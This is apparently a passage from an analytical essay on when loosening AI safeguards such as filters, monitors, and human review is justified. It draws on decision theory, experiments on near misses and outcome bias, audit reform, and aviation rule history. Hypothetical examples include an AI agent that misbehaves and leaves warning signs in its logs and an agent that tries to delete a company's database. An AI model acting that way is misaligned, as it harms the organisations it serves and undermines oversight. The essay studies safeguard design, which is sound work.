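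Option value is a reason to keep a safeguard only when further information could help resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, *Quasi-option value*, from the OECD, explains that delay gains nothing. Waiting can also do permanent damage. In the OECD's example of global warming, acting early commits money that can't be recovered, but acting late allows irreversible warming. A biology filter that obstructs vaccine research could put a developer in the same position. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. For safeguards too, a bad estimate of Δp or L can easily matter more than any refinement about timing.

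### How long a bad relaxation lasts

A developer can undo a change only after it notices that something is wrong. If harm arrives at a steady daily rate, then

expected harm before restoration = daily harm rate × (detection time + restoration time) × L.

Suppose the relaxation causes harm at a rate of 0.001 a day. If staff notice the problem after 30 days and need one day to restore the safeguard, the expected harm is 0.031 of L. If they notice after 330 days, it is about 0.33 of L. These figures use the expected number of harmful events; the chance of at least one in the 330-day case is slightly lower, at 28%. Restoration takes only one day in both cases, so being able to switch a filter back on within minutes reduces the expected harm much less than noticing the problem sooner.

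Monitors are the hardest safeguards to loosen reversibly because detection depends on them. Suppose an agent has begun to misbehave and leaves one warning sign in its logs each day. If staff review a random tenth of the logs, they will find a sign after ten days on average. If the company cuts reviews to one log in a hundred, the average wait rises to 100 days. At the same harm rate and with one day for restoration, expected harm rises from 0.011L to 0.101L, although the agent's behavior has not changed. The company will also see fewer alarms, which it may take as proof that the old level of review was excessive. To avoid this mistake, it could keep the full review running on a random sample of traffic and compare what the two levels find.

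Releasing a model's weights makes restoration impossible. Weights are the numbers that a model uses to turn inputs into outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites can take a released model down, which stops many casual users, but motivated people can still find copies and strip out the safeguards. The developer can neither monitor these people properly nor make them install a fix. Because restoration never happens, a harm rate of 0.001 a day produces an expected loss equal to L in under three years. In July 2026, days before the planned release of a Chinese model's weights, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests.

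Releasing weights is not always a mistake. According to the same international report, the benefits to researchers and poorer users may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. But the developer has to decide whether they do before the release, as with the permanent relaxation in the table, and so needs stronger evidence than it would for a change it could undo.

### Why reversible steps still accumulate

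A developer may also be able to restore a safeguard but never do it. In the earlier example, the option to restore the filter was worth 5 units because the developer was certain to use it if harm appeared. With only a 50% chance that it would restore the filter, the option is worth 2.5 units, and if it never would, the reversible relaxation is worth no more than the permanent one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, similarly counts a sequence of decisions in a business pilot as a real option only if the company has a credible right to choose later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make.

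Several ordinary pressures can stop a company from restoring a safeguard. Customers build products around the looser rule and complain if it tightens, while the people a restored safeguard would protect do not know that it would protect them. The staff who ran the old process move to other jobs. Barkett and colleagues identify another pressure in staged deployment, where a company releases a system step by step. If each stage goes ahead unless someone proves the last one failed, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop, as it did at NASA.

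Small steps can then add up to a large risk that nobody approved. Suppose a company makes 20 relaxations, each adding 0.0001 to the daily rate of harm. It approves each one assuming that staff could detect a problem and reverse the change within 31 days, for an expected loss of 0.0031L. If all 20 are still in place for a year, the expected loss is 0.73L. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same pattern in successive releases of model weights, where each adds an acceptable risk and the total becomes substantial.

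A drifting organisation can easily meet the reversibility criterion, since most software settings can go back to their old values in a day. Better evidence would be an occasion when the organisation restored a safeguard, especially to its own disadvantage. An expiry date on a relaxation also helps, because the old safeguard returns unless someone makes a new case for leaving it off. An expiry date stops helping if renewal becomes a formality, so it matters whether the organisation has ever let a relaxation lapse.

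### Conditions stated in advance

To precommit is to limit one's later choices because one expects to be tempted to choose badly. A developer might write down in January which test result would justify narrowing a filter in June. By June the sales team may have promised the change to a customer, and a mediocre result may look good enough. If people outside the team have a copy of the January document, it is harder to weaken the requirement unnoticed. Many AI developers' safety frameworks contain if-then commitments of this kind.

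A well-known problem with precommitment is that people abandon rules that no longer suit them. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for rules that a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. They study a cap on how fast a firm can scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one the regulator can keep to without binding itself. A stated condition that responds to evidence should therefore be easier to keep than a fixed date or a permanent ban. However, their regulator's goals stay the same throughout. In normalization of deviance, people's sense of what is dangerous changes, so they may sincerely no longer see why the old condition mattered.

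Stated conditions also help outsiders judge evidence. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) holds that a test result supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the result agrees with the claim and the claim would very likely have done worse on the test if it were false.

Suppose a developer claims that a narrower filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, and the filter blocks all 20 that the developer tries. A filter that missed exactly 1% would block all 20 about 82% of the time, so the result hardly supports the claim. With 300 requests, that figure falls to 5%, so passing is stronger evidence. A filter that misses one request in 3,000 would pass the longer test about 90% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 18 between it and the filter that misses 1%.

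Now suppose the developer runs ten different tests of 300 requests and reports only the best result. If the tests are independent, the bad filter has a 40% chance of passing at least one, and the good filter is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, although the published result looks the same. Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects. If a condition specifies the test beforehand, outsiders can detect them by checking whether the reported test is the promised one.

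Some statisticians hold that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the data came in. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which says that all the evidence in the data lies in how probable each hypothesis makes them. Mayo objects that for any result, somebody can later construct a hypothesis on which that result was certain. The disagreement matters less here than it seems, because on either view an outsider who sees only the best of ten tests should discount that result, since the relevant data include the developer's choice of what to report. If outsiders see all ten results, they need the January document much less. Stated conditions are therefore most useful when the organisation controls what others see, as AI developers usually do.

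### How stated conditions fail

Conditions stated in advance can be too vague to test. A company that promises to loosen a filter "when confident in the model's safety" can claim to have met the condition at any time. Scientists face a similar problem when they file a dated plan before a study. In *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, Rubin (2024) notes that vague plans are less able to expose biased selection, and that some methodologists therefore want plans to include computer code that evaluates the results automatically. A developer could similarly publish a script that counts missed requests and prints pass or fail.

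A precise condition can also be too easy to meet. "Loosen the filter after 10,000 uses without an incident" is clear and written in advance, but a dangerous system could well meet it while the filter was still stopping most of the harm. This risk is greatest when the people who want the relaxation both write the condition and judge whether it has been met. Barkett and colleagues observe that AI developers currently define, conduct and enforce the evaluations meant to constrain them. A team in that position may have seen early results before choosing the threshold, in which case the condition was not really stated in advance.

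Gaming can ruin a good condition. If engineers know the 300 test requests, they can adjust the filter until it blocks all of them but still misses slight variations. Bad filters will then pass as well as good ones, so the likelihood ratio drops towards 1. To prevent this, somebody outside the team has to keep the test requests secret until the filter is final.

Conditions can also become outdated. Suppose a developer decides to stop requiring human approval of an agent's code changes once fewer than 1% contain serious errors. At the time, the agent makes ten small changes a day. Two years later it meets the target, but it makes 1,000 changes a day and can alter the payment system. The permitted number of serious errors has risen from one every ten days to ten a day, and each could do more harm. Dropping human approval would then be unjustified, even though the developer's condition had been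 met.

The natural remedy is to let people depart from the plan for good reasons, but Rubin argues that this gives up much of what the plan was for. If a procedure permits any deviation that seems to improve a study, nobody knows how many deviations would occur over many repetitions, so nobody can calculate how often the procedure would pass a false claim. In his view, such a plan makes a test's severity no easier to judge than having no plan. That is probably too strong for safeguards, because when a company has published a condition, everyone can at least see that it departed from it, and the company has to explain why. But his argument counts against treating a stated condition as satisfied when the company has revised it along the way.

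Some justified relaxations are unforeseen. During an outbreak of poisonings, for example, a hospital might find that a chemistry filter blocks its doctors' questions about an antidote. No condition stated in advance covers the case, and insisting on one would leave patients without help. Outsiders can still examine the reasons for the relaxation. Rubin points to the philosopher Karl Popper's older idea of severity, which does not depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Popper divided the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the developer's explanation makes a test result certain and outsiders would otherwise have given it a 20% chance, the ratio is 5. If they would have given it a 90% chance, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the result adds little support for the explanation.

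The developer can also state a condition late, by exempting the hospital for a week, writing down what would count as misuse and checking the new traffic against that. This restores some of the discipline of a condition set in advance, since nobody has yet seen the new data. Safeguards for a new technology will often need such unplanned changes, so the lack of a stated condition is weak evidence of drift. It is much more suspicious when a company fails a clear condition and then finds an unforeseen reason to go ahead.

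### When a reviewer's approval is informative

An outside reviewer's approval is informative only if the reviewer would refuse some bad proposals. If a reviewer approves 95% of justified relaxations and 95% of those that result from drift, outsiders learn nothing from its approval. If it approves only 40% of those that result from drift, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4, and an observer who began at even odds should become about 70% confident that the relaxation is justified. A refusal from this more selective reviewer would be stronger evidence, lowering the observer's confidence from 50% to about 8%.

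A reviewer's refusal rate can mislead outsiders about how strict it is. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides on government requests for secret surveillance, approved 99% of wiretap applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. The court replied in its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) that the figure omitted applications that the government had altered or withheld, often after a sign that a judge would refuse. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes to the information supplied or the powers granted. Ordinary federal courts refused even less often. The technology magazine CIO reported that, according to Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court, they turned down five of 13,593 wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012.

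A reviewer's refusal rate is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches bad proposals, because applicants may send fewer bad proposals to a strict reviewer. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 90% of bad proposals, and applicants, knowing this, send only 10 bad ones in every 1,000. The reviewer refuses nine and lets one through. Now suppose a lax reviewer catches only 10%, and applicants send 90 bad proposals in every 1,000. This reviewer also refuses nine, but lets 81 through.

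The share of proposals that a reviewer changes is more informative, but only if the changes matter. The surveillance court's count covered three months and did not separate major corrections from minor ones. Texas Public Radio (2013) also noted the court's statement that its legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week. These meetings could help staff stop bad applications early, or they could lead staff to adopt the government's view. One could test a reviewer's strictness directly by mixing proposals with known flaws in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the reviewer refuses.

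Even a strict reviewer adds little if they overlook the same flaws as the developer. Suppose the developer overlooks 20% of dangerous flaws. If a reviewer independently overlooks 20%, only 4% get past both. But if the reviewer relies on the same tests and overlooks 80% of the flaws the developer missed, 16% get past both. Another reviewer using those tests would hardly help. This is a particular problem in AI because, as Barkett and colleagues argue, people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems mainly by building them. The best-qualified outsiders may therefore have learned their methods at the companies they review.

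Reviewers also depend on the developer for data. If a developer runs ten tests and shares only the best result, an honest reviewer can confirm every figure and still approve a bad filter. Barkett and colleagues describe a more extreme dependence in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. They call for AI evaluators who don't need the developer's cooperation to get access, are funded by other sources and can publish their findings.

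The funding matters because a reviewer who refuses may lose next year's contract, while a mistaken approval may never come to light. Researchers have tested a different way of paying auditors in a trial in Gujarat, India. Payment can also distort the choice of reviewer, even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose a developer can approach three honest reviewers in turn, each of whom would approve a relaxation that results from drift 40% of the time. If their judgements are independent, the developer has a 78% chance of obtaining at least one approval. Since a justified relaxation would almost certainly obtain one too, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 2.4 to 1.3. A developer can rule this out by publicly naming its reviewer before the review starts and agreeing to publish the verdict either way.

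Stricter reviewers may also block more justified relaxations. If the public would blame a reviewer for any disaster but never for a useless filter, the reviewer has good reason to refuse sound proposals. Suppose it refuses 95% of relaxations that result from drift and 60% of justified ones. Its approval would be strong evidence that a relaxation is justified, with a likelihood ratio of 8. Its refusal would lower an observer's confidence that the relaxation is justified only from 50% to 39%, and most of the safeguards that should be loosened would stay in place.

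## Experiments on people: near misses, stated conditions and auditors

Probability theory and decision theory describe how people should treat a clean record, a stated condition or a reviewer's approval, and psychologists and economists have tested what people do. Their experiments show that people give decision-makers too much credit for good luck. Researchers in medicine and psychology report far fewer successes when they have to state their tests in advance, and auditors report more honestly when the firms they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

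### Why near misses can be reassuring

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and did not, partly by luck. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's customer database and fails only because it mistypes the database's name. The company loses nothing, but it now knows that its agent will attempt such a deletion.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people learn from near misses. Their participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants, including those from NASA, rated the manager about the same after a near miss, when good luck had prevented a failure, as after a success. Their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

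In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on past failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. In a computer version, students planned a vehicle's daily operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage and received payoffs. People who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

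They did so because they felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This makes drift harder for an outsider to detect, because a company's official risk estimate could stay the same for years while its staff became steadily more willing to take that risk.

Some reassurance after a near miss can be rational. A failed deletion is evidence that the agent tries to delete things more often than expected, but also that its attempts do damage less often. Suppose a company thinks the agent makes a dangerous attempt in either 1% or 20% of months, and that an attempt does harm either 1% or 50% of the time, with even odds in each case. The company's estimate of the monthly risk is 10.5% × 25.5%, or 2.7%. After a month with one harmless attempt, its estimate of how often attempts occur rises to 19.1%, and its estimate of how often they do harm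 falls to 17.4%. The monthly risk rises to 3.3%, so the company should be more worried than before.

If the company had already known how often the agent made such attempts, the same event could only have reassured it. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this sort of updating explained their results and concluded that it probably did not, because people's sense of danger had fallen but not necessarily the probability they assigned to failure.

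### How the description of a near miss changes decisions

People's reactions to a near miss also depend on how someone describes it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real expertise.

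In *Close encounters*, an article for the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. People given the vulnerable description take more precautions than people given the resilient one. The vulnerable description may only cancel the false reassurance, though, because the comparison does not show that it makes people more careful than hearing nothing would.

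A company usually writes the first description of its own near misses, so it can influence how much people worry about them. "The agent's deletion attempt failed" and "a typing error saved the database" could describe the same event. The first description makes the system sound resilient, which is sometimes accurate, for example when a permission check stopped the deletion as its designers intended. In that case, the event is a reason to keep the check.

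Expertise does not seem to provide much protection. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied decisions about storms and floods. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after a near miss.

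These experiments mostly asked people what they would do in invented situations, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions, which suggests that near misses do not always make people complacent. However, the residents faced a new, visible storm with fresh official warnings, whereas staff who oversee an AI agent may see nothing new between one near miss and the next.

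Organisations may also stop recording near misses. A study co-authored by the business professor Peter Madsen examined anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was weak, and reporting improved when it emphasised safety over other goals. The study compared periods at one agency, so other changes could have contributed. But it suggests that a falling count of near misses is poor evidence for loosening a safeguard unless the count comes from a source other than staff reports, such as an automatic log.

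Together, these studies support requiring new evidence, not just an absence of failures, before relaxing a safeguard. Uneventful use makes people bolder whether or not the system has become safer, so a company's growing confidence is a poor guide to whether it has learned anything.

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome reveals nothing more about the quality of the decision. This bias is hard to demonstrate because outcomes often are informative. A surgeon whose patient dies, for example, may have ignored a warning that we don't know about. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, addressed this by telling participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities.

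Their first experiment gave 20 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 15 medical cases. In one, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. Participants read two well-separated versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died, and rated the decision in each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good. They gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs, a lower one in 9% and the same one in the rest.

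Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too. Four of the eight wrongly thought they had ignored the outcomes.

Three further experiments, with 41, 40 and 29 participants, tested other explanations. The same bias appeared with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more than the odds. It also appeared in predictions of a doctor's future competence, even after Baron and Hershey excluded people who thought outcomes should affect those predictions.

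The gambling experiment also found that people judge cautious choices by what would have happened otherwise. Participants used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate a man's decision to take a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. They rated it 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when told it would have paid $300. The same bias could affect how people judge a developer that keeps a strict filter. If a rival removes a similar filter and nothing happens, the first developer may look foolish, even if keeping the filter was the better decision given what was known at the time.

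The fifth experiment is the most relevant to drift. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making whether they would let a fellow student choose between card decks on their behalf. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". In some versions, the fellow student first chose the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a losing card from the mystery deck, because the loss suggests that the deck contains fewer red cards, but it makes less sense after a winning card.

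Participants preferred the student who had switched for the worse reason but won both times. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student decide and one became less so. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. How a developer responds to bad news is one of the better signs of whether it is learning, but these participants mostly overlooked a sensible response because it happened to end badly.

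Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their analysis in advance and repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one ending, so nobody could compare the two versions. The physician's decision scored 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. The bias therefore seems real and fairly large, although the replication used a single medical scenario. Everyone was also told the outcome, so the study cannot separate extra credit for success from extra blame for failure.

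One result differed from the original. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the successful operation higher. The others may have answered as they did to justify a rating they had just made. Still, if most people think it is correct to judge by results, telling them to avoid outcome bias may not help much.

It is partly reasonable for outsiders to judge by results. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are most useful to a judge who knows little about what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has reason to mislead the judge. People looking at an AI company from outside are often in this position. But bad outcomes are more informative than good ones. Suppose 1% of justified relaxations and 5% of drifting ones cause an accident within a year. For an observer who starts at even odds, an accident raises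 the probability of drift to 83%, while a year without one lowers it only to 49%.

Outcome bias also works against justified relaxation. If a company loosens a filter for good reasons and someone then misuses the model, the public will probably conclude that the decision was reckless. Companies that expect this reaction may keep useless safeguards. Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing a decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which people showed less outcome bias if the researchers first drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions. An evaluator could go further and assess a relaxation in writing before learning what happened next.

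### What happens when people state their tests in advance

Medical research provides evidence for stating conditions in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome publicly in advance, only two (8%) did.

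The treatments had not necessarily become worse. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a registered main outcome, their researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result, and the success rate would have looked much as it did before 2000. A developer that runs ten filter tests and reports only the best one is also choosing which result to present after seeing them all.

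But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and did not randomly assign trials to registration. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and journals tightened their reporting rules around the same time. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but the study cannot show how much.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from the same era. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they turn out to be. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports.

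If the two groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses and the registered reports had always been right, 44 of every 100 hypotheses would have been true and 56 false. The ordinary papers would have supported all 44 true ones and 52 of the 56 false ones. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, so readers would learn almost nothing from it about whether the hypothesis was true.

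The real figure is probably better than that, because researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and 41 of the 71 were attempts to replicate earlier work. But even among the 30 original studies, the first hypothesis was supported only half the time. The format also combines a stated plan with outside review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the plan. For AI developers, this suggests that a stated condition would work best alongside a promise to publish the result even if the safeguard has to stay.

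In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin studied whether managers act on bad news. They put managers in charge of a simulated product launch and then gave them results poor enough to justify abandoning it. Managers who had approved the launch tended to continue anyway. Committing to a stopping rule in advance or handing the decision to someone who had not approved the launch reduced this tendency.

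The managers could have withdrawn the product at any time, so their reluctance is experimental support for treating reversibility on paper as weak evidence.

The finding about new decision-makers supports independent review, but it may not apply when standards slip gradually. In the simulation, newcomers saw poor results and had no earlier decision to defend. In an organisation that has normalized deviance, newcomers may inherit its idea of what counts as a poor result, as NASA's later managers did before the loss of Columbia. A new decision-maker probably needs the original standard as well as the latest results. The simulation was also short and concerned money, so it could not show whether people would still follow a stopping rule after years without an incident.

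### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the strongest experiment on independent review. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

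The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly assigned 473 factories to this existing system or a reformed one. Under the reform, the regulator randomly chose each factory's auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff checked the auditor's work by repeating some measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

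Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so their incentives mattered more than their personal honesty.

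These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an auditor's approval was. If every violation that auditors reported was real, 52 of every 59 violating factories passed under the existing system, as did all the compliant ones. A compliant factory was therefore about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a violating one, so a pass would raise an observer's confidence that a factory complied from 50% to 53%. If the 80% reduction in false passes applied equally to particulates, about ten of the 59 violators would pass under the reform. The ratio would then be nearly 6, and a pass would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 85%.

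Factories under the reformed system also polluted less, but this effect was more modest. They cut emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had less reason to change. Better audits made the reports much more accurate, but how much factories cut pollution depended on how they expected the regulator to use those reports. Similarly, an honest review of a relaxed AI safeguard may reduce harm only if someone can restore the safeguard when the review finds problems.

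The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. A company that lets someone else choose its reviewer but still pays the fee cannot assume it will get the same benefit.

AI reviewers also have a harder job than Gujarat's auditors. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. No comparable instrument measures the chance that a looser filter will help someone build a weapon, and experts may disagree about what the limit should be. Repeat checks would work best for narrower questions, such as whether a filter blocked the share of test requests the developer reported.

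### Testing whether people can recognise drift

None of these experiments asked people to tell justified relaxations from drift. Aiyer and colleagues' participants judged one reasonable operation with two possible endings, and Gujarat's auditors measured something that had a correct value. The results show that certain conditions make people's judgements or reports more accurate, but they do not give the likelihood ratio for any of the four criteria when applied to a relaxed safeguard.

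A more direct experiment could give reviewers a set of proposals to loosen AI safeguards. All the proposals would sound equally confident, but the evidence would support only some of them. In the others, the baseline would have shifted or the company would have replaced a test after failing it. Researchers could randomly vary whether reviewers saw the original standard, a condition stated in advance or a record of uneventful use, and count how many proposals of each kind the reviewers approved.

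Such an experiment would need many proposals. If reviewers approved 40% of 50 drifting proposals, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. Even if they were known to approve 95% of justified proposals, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6. Before the reviewers began, the researchers would also have to decide which proposals were justified, which might be easier with invented cases than with real ones. Reviewers may also recognise real cases and remember how they ended.

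## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and biology

Airlines, biologists and nuclear engineers have asked regulators to loosen safeguards they thought too strict. Some of these relaxations have held up for decades, while others ended in fatal crashes or a badly corroded reactor. Outcomes help to sort the cases, but a fair judgement of each decision must be based on what people knew when they made it.

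### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

US rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine, so that if one engine failed, the other would have to run for at most an hour. The limit reflected the engines in use when regulators wrote it. As engines improved, airlines pressed for longer routes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed the limit in steps. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), it allowed 75 minutes in parts of the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988.

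The two big steps came with conditions. The FAA looked at how often a given combination of aircraft and engine suffered an engine shutdown in flight, and at how long the airline had flown it. These were the requirements under the 1988 guidance:

| Limit | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience required of the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | No rate specified | None |
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
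| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit |

A longer diversion limit did not have to make flights more dangerous. Suppose a twin-engine flight lasts eight hours and, in the worst case, the nearest airport is always as far away as the rule permits. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops is 0.0008, and the chance that the other stops during a two-hour diversion is 0.0001. The chance of losing both is the product of these, or 8 in 100 million. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and with a three-hour diversion, it is about 2 in 100 million. By this measure the risk fell to about a quarter, because the stricter engine requirement more than offset the extra hour.

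Nobody could have established this by counting crashes. By the rule of three, a bound of 2 in 100 million requires 150 million flights without a double failure. At the 2004 rate of just over 1,000 extended twin-engine flights a day worldwide, that many flights would have taken about 400 years.

Single shutdowns, on the other hand, are common enough to count. The FAA wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judged an engine, though it would accept fewer if other evidence compensated. The 180-minute standard allowed at most five shutdowns in that time. An engine with a true rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours would have only a 1.5% chance of meeting that limit, while one with a true rate of 0.01 would have a 96% chance. The likelihood ratio between them is about 65, far higher than for any clean record in the earlier examples. The FAA also examined the cause of each shutdown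 and listed the fixes aircraft needed before they could fly the longer routes.

For Boeing's 777, the FAA accepted other evidence in place of years of service. Boeing had to show that it had removed the design flaws behind earlier shutdowns, pass demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for catching problems early. Time in service had only ever been a way of finding the causes of shutdowns. Although one could say the FAA loosened the conditions for relaxing a safeguard, it replaced time in service with evidence about those causes.

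Some of the smaller steps look worse. In 1985 the FAA let airlines extend the 120-minute limit by 15%, to 138 minutes. It dropped the provision in 1988 and brought it back in 1994. In 2000, at the industry's request, it extended the 180-minute limit by the same 15%, to 207 minutes. Airlines that already had 180-minute approval needed no further experience. The FAA confined the 207-minute limit to the North Pacific, and to days when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal flight. Without these restrictions, repeated 15% increases would double the limit in five steps.

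The evidence behind the main increases in the limit separates them from the decisions about the shuttle's O-rings. Someone who saw only the sequence of 60, 75, 120, 138, 180 and 207 minutes wouldn't see that evidence, and might well mistake the increases for drift, because the limit almost always moved the same way under steady commercial pressure.

### How the FAA handled bad news about extended flights

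The FAA has also rejected the argument from a clean record. When it proposed to extend parts of the long-range rules to airliners with three or four engines, manufacturers and airlines objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that more flights now crossed remote regions while diversion airports were closing, including military airfields at Adak and Wake Island. It cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after take-off, the crew would have to descend, and at the lower altitude the aircraft would not have enough fuel to reach its destination or return to its starting point. Depressurisations had occurred often enough on large aircraft for the FAA to see the problem without an airliner being lost. The final rule covered passenger flights more than 180 minutes from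 an airport. It exempted most cargo flights on aircraft with more than two engines, because the FAA could not justify the cost.

The FAA's response to a near miss was more mixed. In August 2001, a twin-engine airliner lost its fuel through an unnoticed leak and landed without power at an airport in the eastern Atlantic. The FAA called the safe landing "extremely lucky", treating the near miss as a sign of vulnerability rather than resilience. More than five years later, it added a requirement for a warning when fuel runs too low to finish the flight, but existing twin-engine designs could still be approved without it to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

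The FAA showed most clearly in 2018 that it could reverse itself. For about a year, Rolls-Royce engines on some Boeing 787s had been failing, and inspectors kept finding cracked blades. Rolls-Royce then found that at high thrust, the air flowing through the engine could shake certain blades at their natural frequency until they broke. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that this mattered most on extended flights. When one engine fails, the crew increases thrust on the other and may leave it there for hours, which can break that engine's blades.

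The calculation above multiplies the two engines' failure rates, which assumes the failures are independent, but here the first failure made the second more likely. The FAA cut the limit for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140 without waiting for a double failure (AINonline, *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*, 2018). The order took effect on the day it was published, without the usual public comment period, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. As tends to happen, detecting the problem took far longer than restoring the safeguard, but the FAA restored it before anyone died.

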